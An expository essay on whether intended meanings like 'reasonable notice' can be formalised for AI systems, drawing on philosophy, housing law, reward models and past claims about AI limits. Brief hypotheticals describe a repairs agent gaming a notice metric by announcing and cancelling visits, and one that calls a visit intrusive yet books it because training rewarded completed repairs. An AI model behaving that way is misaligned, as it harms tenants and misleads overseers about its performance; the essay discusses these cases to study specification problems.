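# Is a meaning not yet formalised, or can it never be? Two kinds of limit in AI alignment

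## What does it mean to say that a meaning cannot be formalised?

AI alignment is the field of research on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. People convey what they want through a *specification*, which can be a rule, a text, a score or a set of examples that the system is given or trained on. The *intended meaning* of an instruction is what the people giving it want it to cover, including cases they have not thought of yet. To formalise a meaning is to put it into a form that a machine can use, such as stated conditions, a trained scorer or reliably correct behaviour. Specifications often miss part of the intended meaning, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the meanings of words like "fair" and "respectful" can never be formalised. Others attribute the gaps to limited data and immature methods.

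The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before the field existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines with the literal-minded magic of folk tales. In his best-known sentence, he urged us to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want. He was writing about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that we cannot usefully interfere once we have started them, a condition that is easily lost when the sentence is quoted. This implies that people who can still intervene can state their purpose less exactly.

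A research literature took another half century to form. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers and found that publication began in earnest around 2015. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and find that it now covers several aims, from making a system carry out its task reliably to preventing a takeover by far more capable systems. Stating the purpose has remained a problem. The papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed describe people as poor at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers, and as struggling to express a value without concrete examples of it. McKinlay and colleagues found no research that explicitly tried to improve how people express these things, but they searched only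 computer science papers up to November 2023, so such research may well exist in other disciplines or have appeared since.

### A repairs agent and "reasonable notice"

Suppose a company that rents out a few hundred flats uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to book repairs. The agent reads tenants' messages, checks the plumbers' calendars, books visits and writes to the tenants. Its instructions are to get repairs done quickly and to give tenants reasonable notice before anyone enters.

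The company is invented, but the phrase comes from real law. The City of Oakland's *Landlord's Right to Enter & Tenant's Right to Privacy* summarises the Californian rule. A landlord must give "reasonable notice" in writing, with the date, approximate time and purpose of the visit. Twenty-four hours counts as reasonable "in absence of evidence to the contrary". The landlord does not have to give notice in an emergency, and may not abuse the right of access or use it to harass the tenant.

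A programmer can write the 24 hours into the agent's code in an afternoon, but "emergency" is harder to encode. Water coming through a ceiling is an emergency and a dripping tap is not, but whether a dead boiler counts depends on the weather and on who lives in the flat. Here the company at least has past cases the agent might learn from.

English housing law has the same mixture of exact and inexact parts. Awaab's Law is named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould in his home. The government guidance *Awaab's Law* (2025) says that a social landlord must investigate a potential emergency and do the safety work within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The time limit is exact, but landlords have to judge for themselves which hazards trigger it. A later guide to sorting hazards by urgency, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's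 *Awaab's Law* (2026), deliberately gives no thresholds for temperature or quantity of mould. Its standard is what a notional "reasonable landlord" would do, and it illustrates this with cases that resemble a small set of labelled training examples in machine learning. Widespread mould, worst in the only bedroom of a pregnant tenant with respiratory symptoms, is an emergency. Mould throughout the home of two adults with no reported vulnerability is "significant", and an isolated patch above a shower is out of scope.

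Whether a visit is *respectful* is a different sort of question, because the people involved can know all the facts and still disagree about the answer. One tenant works nights and gets a full day's notice that a plumber will come at nine in the morning. Another gets six visits in a month, each correctly announced. The landlord may see nothing wrong in either case, while the tenants may feel hounded.

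The company will also want to know how well the agent is doing, and will probably measure this with a number, such as the share of visits announced at least 24 hours ahead. That number would be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. An agent could score 100 per cent by warning every flat every morning of a possible visit the next day and then cancelling nearly all of the visits. Tenants would still not know when to expect the plumber.

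Instead of counting hours, the company could show its housing staff pairs of draft notices, ask which of each pair is better, and train a model to predict their choices. This *reward model* scores new notices by how much people would probably prefer them, and developers can then train the agent to score well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this technique among the ways to learn an objective without writing it out. The score is subtler than a count of hours, but it is still a proxy because it predicts what the housing staff liked, which may differ from what the tenants would have liked. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that reward models, preference data and written principles all shift the alignment problem to the specification itself.

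Instead of always relying on its own estimate, the agent can refer a doubtful booking to a manager, or accept a manager's decision to overrule one. Both are forms of *deference*, and how much deference the company needs depends on which kind of limit it faces.

### Temporary and principled limits

Suppose the agent classes a broken boiler as routine, but the tenant is eighty and just home from hospital. The company may have given the agent too few past cases, or left the tenants' circumstances out of the records. In that case the limit is *temporary*, meaning that more data, better methods or more effort would remove it. A limit is *principled* if no such improvement would remove it, for a reason that someone can state. A long run of failures is not such a reason, especially where few people have tried. McKinlay and colleagues' survey searched for work on helping people to express their values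 and found none, which suggests that few had tried to solve that particular problem.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, comes close to the view that the limit is temporary in a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*. Where progress in alignment research is hard to measure, he thinks researchers could "probably" write a rubric (a marking scheme), optimise against it and refine it repeatedly, until cheating it becomes hard enough that automated researchers produce something of interest. He also admits that his team has made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after working on them for much of a year, and that it does not really know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques do not help. If so, the problem may be which tasks happen to have labels, which sounds fixable. But this is only a guess,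 and an unexplained failure looks much the same from outside whether the limit is temporary or permanent.

Spizzirri (2025) takes the other side in *The Specification Trap* and gives three reasons for thinking that the weaknesses of current training methods are "not merely engineering limitations that better data or algorithms will resolve". First, records of what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. Second, some values conflict and have no common measure for ranking them. Third, a widely used system changes the world its makers wrote the specification for.

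Philosophers have argued over some of these reasons for centuries, but even if all of them hold, Spizzirri's conclusion is limited to *closed specifications*, which no longer change in response to the activity they govern. He concedes that he has not proved every conceivable closed workaround impossible. He also regards closed specifications as often adequate for bounded, task-specific tools that people monitor from outside, which is roughly what the repairs agent is. So a company could accept his whole argument and still write 24 hours into the code and leave it unchanged. It would have more reason to worry if it let the agent run its lettings business unmonitored.

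### What "cannot" depends on

The claim that nobody can formalise "reasonable notice" is indefinite until we specify which terms, data and methods may be used, how exact the formalisation must be, and how long it must hold.

Whether a meaning can be formalised can depend entirely on which terms the definition may use. A rule about notice can make an exception for a burst pipe if it may mention emergencies, but not if it may mention only hours. The English test even allows the phrase "reasonable landlord", so its definition covers every case in one line. A reader who doesn't know what a reasonable landlord does will learn little from that line, which is presumably why the ministry added the worked cases. People can define almost any word using other words equally rich in meaning, so anyone who claims that a definition is impossible has to say which words it may not use. Some impossibilities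 of this sort are permanent but harmless: no rule stated only in hours will ever capture reasonable notice, but the company can write a rule that uses other terms too.

Whether a meaning can be formalised also depends on the data and the method. The agent may be unable to learn what the managers treat as an emergency from forty past call-outs, but it may succeed with forty thousand. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a much stronger claim of the same kind. It says that a mathematically complete utility function, a formal measure of how desirable each outcome is, is "fundamentally impossible" to specify, because no computer that could physically exist would be able to map and evaluate all the possibilities. No budget would remove that limit, but it applies to one method, exhaustive evaluation, and a housing manager can recognise an emergency without evaluating all the possibilities.

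The argument also depends on the word "complete", and much depends on how much precision people demand. An agent that agrees with the manager about nineteen emergencies in twenty may still be far from agreeing about all of them, including those nobody has imagined. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, although his title sounds like a flat denial. He thinks no reliable guarantee is available across open-ended use. The Californian rule does not aim at completeness, since 24 hours is the answer only until somebody produces evidence against it.

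Finally, the meaning may change over time. Once tenants are used to following the plumber's van on their phones, they may no longer consider a card through the door the day before to be reasonable notice. The law can change too. The RICS Property Journal, a surveyors' magazine, reported that the earlier English test for a "significant" hazard was whether it posed a significant risk of harm on which a reasonable landlord would act as a matter of urgency. Under the version due on 30 November 2026, if Parliament approves it, the test is whether a reasonable landlord would make the hazard safe within 15 working days. Adding a number to a vague phrase looks like progress in formalising it, but it also changes what the phrase covers. Faults that only large structural works can cure would fall outside it, because no reasonable landlord could finish the works in time. An agent trained on decisions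 under the earlier test could therefore misclassify those faults.

Großmann divides the difficulties of specification somewhat differently, into epistemic, dynamic and normative problems. The epistemic problem (what do people want, and what will an action lead to?) corresponds fairly well to missing data, and the dynamic problem (what if the target changes?) to a moving target. The normative problem, what the target should be, fits less neatly. When landlord and tenant disagree about whether six visits in a month are respectful, there may be no single intended meaning for a specification to match. One could call this a moving target that has not settled yet, but it may never settle.

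### Two opposite mistakes

For the company, the kind of limit matters because it affects how often the agent should ask. If the managers mistake a temporary limit for a principled one, they will keep confirming every emergency by hand long after the agent could have sorted nearly all of them correctly. That wastes their attention for as long as the agent runs. It may also make them less careful, since a person who approves two hundred correct requests a day is likely to stop reading them and miss an incorrect one. Spizzirri, who is sceptical of specifications, also objects that deferring to human judgement on each decision does not scale.

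The managers can also make the opposite error and mistake a principled limit for a temporary one. For six months the agent's view of which visits are respectful has matched the housing staff's, so the managers let it stop asking. But the tenants hold a different view, and another six months of agreement with the staff would not help. If no quantity of records can settle that disagreement, the agent should keep asking, and probably should ask other people as well.

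These mistakes are not equally easy to notice. A manager who has to deal with a queue of needless approvals will complain. But when an agent has stopped asking, nobody collects the answers that would have shown it was wrong, unless the company keeps sending a few randomly chosen cases to a person. Tenants' complaints will reach the office eventually, but only after the visits they are about. Wiener warned that human criticism of a machine may have no effect until long after it is relevant.

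## In what senses can a meaning be formalised?

Someone who claims that nobody can formalise "reasonable notice" may mean that nobody can write down conditions that settle every case. They may also mean that nobody can train a model to score notices correctly, or that no system will ever reliably give tenants reasonable notice. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. The difference matters because a definition, a score and a well-behaved agent have different uses. People can read a written definition and argue about its wording, and they can use a score to rank ten thousand notices or train an agent. An agent that behaves well is useful even if nobody can explain how it does so.

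### Explicit definition

An *explicit definition* states conditions that settle whether a case falls under a concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed the best-known method for producing one, which he called *explication*. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides it into two steps. First, one clarifies the old, inexact concept informally, for instance by listing clear cases where it does and doesn't apply. Then one introduces a new concept and states the rules for using it.

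Carnap's stock example is *fish*. The everyday concept suits a fishmonger, but biologists replaced it with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* and Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The narrower concept excludes whales, which had counted as fish. Carnap did not regard this as a mistake, because the new concept served biological research better.

He judged an explication by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. The new concept should be *similar* enough to the old one to replace it in the uses that matter, though it may classify some cases differently. It should also be more *exact*, and *fruitful*, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or results. *Simplicity* matters least and mainly decides between candidates that do well on the other three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, no replacement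 is the single correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes.

The rule that 24 hours' notice is reasonable looks like an explication. Brun reserves that word for concepts that people rebuild to advance a theory, but he notes that other redefinitions have the same structure and are judged by different criteria. A landlord might keep exactness, simplicity and similarity, and replace fruitfulness with what people can do with the rule. A tenant can check whether a letter arrived in time, two managers counting breaches will get the same number, and a programmer can predict how the agent will treat a new case. The rule is weakest on similarity, since it allows a visit that wakes a night worker at nine in the morning.

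The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once people state them precisely. That may be a good answer for philosophical puzzles, but it would not help the night worker, whose problem is a plumber at the door, not a vague word. When people specify what an AI system should do, they usually care about the old concept, so similarity to it probably deserves more weight than Carnap gave it.

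An explicit definition can be in plain English rather than code or symbols. One of Brun's examples is Thomas Scanlon's account of blame, on which a person is blameworthy for an action if it shows something about their attitudes to others that impairs the relations others can have with them. A housing manager could apply that test, with some effort, but a programmer could not turn it into a few lines of code as it stands. So being unable to code a meaning does not imply being unable to define it.

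### How mathematicians defined "effectively calculable"

The standard example of a successful explication comes from mathematics. Long before the 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a mechanical procedure, such as the school method for long division. A person can follow such a procedure step by step with pencil and paper, without any insight, and be sure of finishing. A function is *effectively calculable* if some such procedure gives its values. The loose notion was enough for showing that a procedure existed, since mathematicians only had to exhibit one. To prove that *no* procedure exists for some problem, they needed a definition, because such a proof has to cover every possible procedure.

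In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately gave formal definitions of effective calculability. Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. Church used a quite different formalism, but the two definitions cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are exactly the effectively calculable functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis lets people replace the informal claim that a function has an effective method with the formal claim that it belongs to a precisely defined set. Church and Turing both used their definitions to prove that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, which they could not have proved just by being good at recognising procedures.

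The philosopher Stewart Shapiro argues in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006) that the informal notion of computability left some cases unsettled before mathematicians sharpened it. On his view, Church and Turing did not find an exact meaning that had been there all along. He draws on Friedrich Waismann, who pointed out in 1945 that ordinary concepts do not settle cases nobody foresaw, and called this *open texture*. If an animal that looked like a cat grew to a gigantic size, we could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that in such a case nothing has yet determined whether the word applies, so the difficulty is not ignorance of the answer. Similarly, suppose a procedure for computing a function needs more steps than anyone could carry out before the sun burns out. The function is still computable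 under Turing's definition, which ignores limits of time and paper, but a mathematician in 1900 could reasonably have decided that it was computable or that it was not.

Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing's work analyses what "computable" means. Turing machines handle symbols, so we must match symbols with numbers before a machine can compute with numbers. The matching must be computable, or a machine could "compute" functions that nobody can calculate. The analysis therefore relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. If Rescorla is right, a definition can pick out exactly the right cases without explaining the concept from scratch, and such a definition would be enough for most engineering purposes.

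A term can have unclear cases and still be given an explicit definition. Mathematicians settled such cases partly by decision, and few people objected because the idealised notion served their purposes and harmed nobody. A landlord who settles the unclear cases of "reasonable" is also making a decision, but one that tenants may well object to.

### Learned model

Carnap observed that scientific concepts often develop in stages, from classifying things as warm, to comparing which is warmer, to measuring temperature in degrees. He allowed that some psychological concepts might never get a good numerical version, in which case researchers should settle for classifying or comparing. Reward models are one kind of *learned model*, a trained function that scores or classifies cases. They turn comparisons into numbers too, but nobody states any conditions for what the numbers measure.

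Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a score, and the chance that a person prefers item A to item B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and each extra point for A multiplies the odds in its favour by e, which is about 2.718.

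Suppose the housing staff compare drafts of a notice about a boiler repair. Draft A says someone will visit some time this week. Draft B names a day and a two-hour slot, and draft C adds a number to ring if the time is inconvenient. The staff prefer B to A three times out of four, or odds of 3 to 1, so B's score must exceed A's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. They prefer C to B two times out of three, which puts C another 0.69 ahead. If A has a score of 0, then B has 1.10 and C has 1.79. Nobody has compared C with A, but a gap of 1.79 means odds of 6 to 1, so the formula predicts that the staff would choose C over A about 86 per cent of the time.

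A real reward model is a neural network rather than a list of scores. It takes in the text of a notice and outputs a score, so it can also score notices that nobody has compared. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore rank the drafts without showing whether any of them is good enough. Since "reasonable" means something like good enough, somebody still has to choose a cut-off. The three-to-one split also gives a gap of 1.10 whether every member of staff wavers or three quarters of them always choose B and the rest always choose A. If the staff usually preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores would fit their choices.

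Paul Christiano and colleagues made the method well known among AI researchers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one experiment, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without defining a backflip. They showed a person pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the answers, using a formula of the Bradley–Terry kind, and the robot trained to get high predicted scores. The person then compared clips of its newer attempts, and the cycle repeated. The robot learned to flip and land upright after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

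This is a small task by current standards, but it shows that people can teach a concept by recognising better and worse examples of it, without putting the difference into words. A few conditions on height, rotation and landing would probably have defined a backflip well enough, so the task does not show that the difference could not be put into words.

A learned model can score any notice in a fraction of a second, which makes it convenient for training an agent. However, a hard search for high scores can also expose errors in the scores. The model is much harder to inspect than a definition. Nobody can tell by looking at it why a notice got 1.79, and managers can check it only by comparing its scores with people's judgements on a sample of notices. To find out how it will score an unusual notice, they generally have to run it.

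### Demonstrated competence

A system has *demonstrated competence* if it reliably acts as a concept requires, whether or not anyone can extract a definition or a score from it. People already show this kind of competence. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning, and a witty person may be unable to give a recipe for jokes. Ryle also argued that acting skilfully cannot always require consulting a rule first. People can consult rules badly, for example by picking the wrong one, and if consulting a rule well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever start.

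In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed the distinction. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to ride it, even if she can only point to that way by demonstrating it. The dispute has limited bearing on formalisation because, even if Ryle is right, his regress shows only that a skilled person need not consult stated rules. An observer might still be able to write down rules that fit everything she does, so the claim that no rules could fit needs a further argument.

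In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) looks for unstated knowledge in language models, which are trained mainly to predict the next word of a text. She borrows three grades of knowing a rule from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system *conforms* to a rule if its outputs match the rule. It has *explicit* knowledge if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed. It has *tacit* knowledge, the grade in between, if it stores no statement of the rule but the same internal mechanism handles all the cases the rule covers.

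Conformity proves little, as Budding illustrates with a network that tells cats from dogs. It may be tracking ear shape or pupil shape, and both rules fit until someone shows it a dog with slitted pupils. She also describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that happened to appear on all the horse pictures. The test images came from the same collection, so the tests missed the error. Similarly, a repairs agent could seem to recognise emergencies when it is only reacting to capital letters in tenants' messages.

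To distinguish tacit knowledge from conformity, researchers have to intervene inside the system. Budding's main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, on an early language model called GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence about a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back, and identified certain middle layers. When they edited the weights in those layers so that the model placed the tower in Rome, the change carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, editing one should not have affected the others.

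Davies himself thought that neural networks of this general kind could not have tacit knowledge, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context and so have no identical feature to trigger a shared mechanism. Budding replies that similar representations are enough, and that language models have similar representations for inputs with similar meanings. She calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases, and others affected facts that should not have changed. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work, edits in other parts of the network succeeded about as often, which casts doubt on whether Meng's team had located the fact. The location of the Eiffel Tower is also a much simpler matter than whether a visit is respectful.

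Budding's account also shows that competence without a definition can involve either kind of limit. If an agent's mechanism for recognising emergencies is merely hard to interpret, the missing definition is a temporary limit, because better tools would let researchers describe the mechanism. But Budding allows for mechanisms that guide behaviour yet couldn't be described in meaningful terms even in principle. The limit would then be principled, although the agent would still sort emergencies correctly. She adds that whether a mechanism can be described depends partly on the describer's vocabulary, since a mechanism that makes no sense in everyday terms may make sense in technical ones.

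### Have language models already formalised human values?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had already made much progress on the *value identification problem*, which some researchers had expected to be very hard. This is roughly the problem of giving a machine a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett was addressing people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had described the problem and had long warned that advanced AI would be difficult to align. One of their illustrations was Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who orders a broom to fill a cauldron. The room floods because his order left out everything else he cared about. MIRI's 2017 research agenda called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for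 simple tasks".

Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was probably on the way to an adequate solution. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their literal words meant something else. He argued that people could now ask a machine whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer, nearly as reliable as an average person's. They could not get that from a system that understood human values but lied about them or stayed silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

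Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that he had never expected a very capable AI to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the hard part was getting the system to pursue human values, and that it could know them perfectly well without pursuing them. In his view, the complexity of human values still matters because developers have to get something large and intricate into the system's preferences. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares also objected that a model that knows to call an ambulance for a woman in labour has not done the hard part of specifying values, which is to identify something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. Soares doubted that people's answers to ethical questions contain that information.

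Another participant pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is also a very short specification, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This seems fair as a point about convenience, but it does not explain why the rest of the system would act on the model's advice.

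Part of the quarrel was over what MIRI had said, and the passages that Barnett quotes give some support to both sides. They present specifying human values as hard. But the 2017 agenda also warned that even if a system is smart enough to work out the intended goals, its developers must still make it pursue them. It compared values with cats, which a system can learn to recognise in pictures even though a programmer can hardly write a rule that picks them out. So MIRI had distinguished writing a definition from learning a concept before GPT-4 existed. However, Rob Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such ability with language so early.

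Barnett describes what he wanted as an "explicit function", but GPT-4 contains no readable statement of conditions. It answers questions competently, and people can turn its answers into scores by asking for marks out of ten. That was real progress, and it weakens any argument that values are too complex for a machine to learn. But a model that answers well may still act badly. When asked whether a sixth visit in a month is respectful, a repairs agent might answer that it is intrusive, yet book it anyway because its training rewarded completed repairs.

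Looking back a year later, Barnett put more weight on how models act. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as users intend and do not pursue a literal reading to an extreme. This is better evidence against the *Fantasia* story than good answers to ethical questions are. But it comes mostly from ordinary use, where models seldom have the power or incentive to pursue a flawed goal very far.

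### Why a limit in one sense need not be a limit in another

The repairs company may find it easy to formalise a meaning in one sense but impossible in another. It has no short definition of an emergency, but a model trained on enough past call-outs might identify emergencies well. By contrast, a programmer can define the 24-hour minimum in one line, but a model that learns from the staff's preferences may miss it, because the staff might prefer a friendly, detailed notice sent 23 hours ahead to a curt one sent 25 hours ahead. The model would then predict the staff's choices correctly and still break the rule.

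A person or an agent can be competent at something without being able to define it or score it consistently. A housing manager may treat tenants tactfully for thirty years, yet be unable to define tact, and give the same letter six out of ten on Monday and eight on Friday. Conversely, a model that scores notices very well may be hopeless at arranging visits around a plumber's calendar.

The company also needs different things at different times. To train the agent, it needs a score, and from day to day it mostly needs the visits to go well. If a tenant takes it to court over a visit, it will have to state its grounds, because a score of 1.79 will be a weak defence. The claim that nobody can formalise "reasonable notice" should therefore worry the company only if the claim is about a form the company needs for its current task.

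Some limits affect every form. Changing the form will not settle the dispute between landlord and tenants over six visits in a month, because a definition, a score or an agent's behaviour would each have to take a side. With other limits, changing the form may help. A learned model may succeed where a definition would be too long to write, and someone may be able to write a rule where a model has too few examples.

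## How often have supposed limits of formalisation moved?

Since the 1950s sceptics have named things that computers would never do, and computers now do many of them. Whether this record shows that every limit on formalising meaning will eventually be overcome depends on why each limit seemed permanent and on what changed: an explicit definition, a learned model or demonstrated competence.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

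The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel estimated that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. Bar-Hillel (1953) ruled out fully automatic, accurate translation in the near future because he thought it would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or both. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone today.

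Seven years later, in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he went much further and claimed to have an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

Bar-Hillel set out the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work that out. Readers rely on knowing how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and no dictionary gave a machine that knowledge.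 He also rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's suggestion that enough surrounding text would settle the meaning of any word. He thought this held only for intelligent readers, who supply the missing knowledge themselves.

His colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense, since anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. They infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

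Today's language models correctly translate the toy-box passage and new passages like it, although Bar-Hillel had expected any fix for his sentence to fail on the next example. These passages alone can't show whether the models match an average qualified translator in every language and type of text.

Bar-Hillel's argument failed because it assumed that people would have to write down the knowledge from outside language that a translator needs. Macklovitch (1995) still read the argument as showing that a translator needs such knowledge and the ability to reason about it, and that may well be true. The best-known attempt to write the knowledge down was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and whose staff spent decades entering common-sense statements in logic by hand. Modern translation systems instead learned from huge quantities of text, which is close to what Bar-Hillel had described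 in 1953. His 1953 forecast, which stated its conditions, has held up better than his later unconditional one.

So has his practical advice. He warned against smooth translations that are right about 95 per cent of the time, because readers may be unable to spot the other 5 per cent. He preferred a machine that showed a human editor the possible readings and let the editor choose.

### Dreyfus on what rules leave out

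Hubert Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, criticised AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He rejected the assumption that explicit rules, applied to explicit facts, could capture whatever people do intelligently. People in a familiar situation notice what matters without sorting through everything they know. Dreyfus traced this ability to their bodies, needs and shared way of life. A program with a long list of facts would still have to work out which ones were relevant.

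Chess became the popular test of Dreyfus's views, partly because he had disparaged early chess programs and then lost to one in 1967. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is not how Dreyfus thought masters play. The win therefore didn't show that he was wrong about human skill, even if he was wrong about what machines would achieve.

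Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously, since they learn from examples rather than from stated rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like human needs and a human body. By 2026, language models with neither of these could hold long conversations and write mathematical proofs, so his doubt looks mistaken, at least for work with text. His original criticism has held up better, because nobody made these systems work by writing down rules for what is relevant.

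### Polanyi's paradox

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Someone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because they could state the procedure, but they struggled with work that needed judgement, flexibility or common sense, because the people who did it couldn't explain how they did it.

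This explains a good deal about software written by hand, but it stops being an obstacle once a machine can learn the task from examples. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, trained on records of human games and on games against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It included a network that had learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position, which strong players judge partly by feel.

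In 2014, Autor considered machine learning as a way around Polanyi's paradox but found its results uneven. By 2024, he was writing that AI can acquire tacit knowledge from examples. Polanyi's observation about people still holds, since Go professionals can't say everything they know. Nobody can recover the missing explanation from AlphaGo's weights either.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that he hoped would be hard to game. In the standard example, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Examiners would use one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, so a trick like always picking the nearest noun would score 50 per cent, while people score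 around 95.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to create or improve the test, describe what happened next in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The only competition, in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems intended as a preliminary round. The best of six systems got 58 per cent. Most of the others relied on knowledge their makers had entered for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. By November 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems had reached 90.1 per cent.

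Kocijan and colleagues do not think this showed common sense. In one standard version, 37 of the 273 sentences could be answered from word associations. For example, when a storm brings a tree down on a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs, not trees. Scores also fell considerably when other researchers corrected for lax marking and overlaps with the training data. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to do what people do with common sense. They now regard that as a mistake, which Deep Blue's victory at chess could have taught them to avoid.

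Some of them may have raised their standard after systems met it, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Davis in February 2011, years before any system did well, that the challenge would attract clever brute-force methods that solved it without any understanding. Their remark that common sense remained a major challenge for AI was about the models of 2022, so it is poor evidence about those of 2026. A new score on the old sentences would not be much better evidence, because the sentences have been public for so long that current models have probably trained on them.

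The limit moved in the sense that AI systems showed more competence, at least on the test, but nobody defined common sense. Even the test's designers could not say exactly what made a good schema, since their conditions included a "natural" reading and the absence of any "simple" word association.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

Machines have recently begun to produce explicit definitions as well. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Autoformalisation* is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a language like Lean.

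On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*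 (2026).

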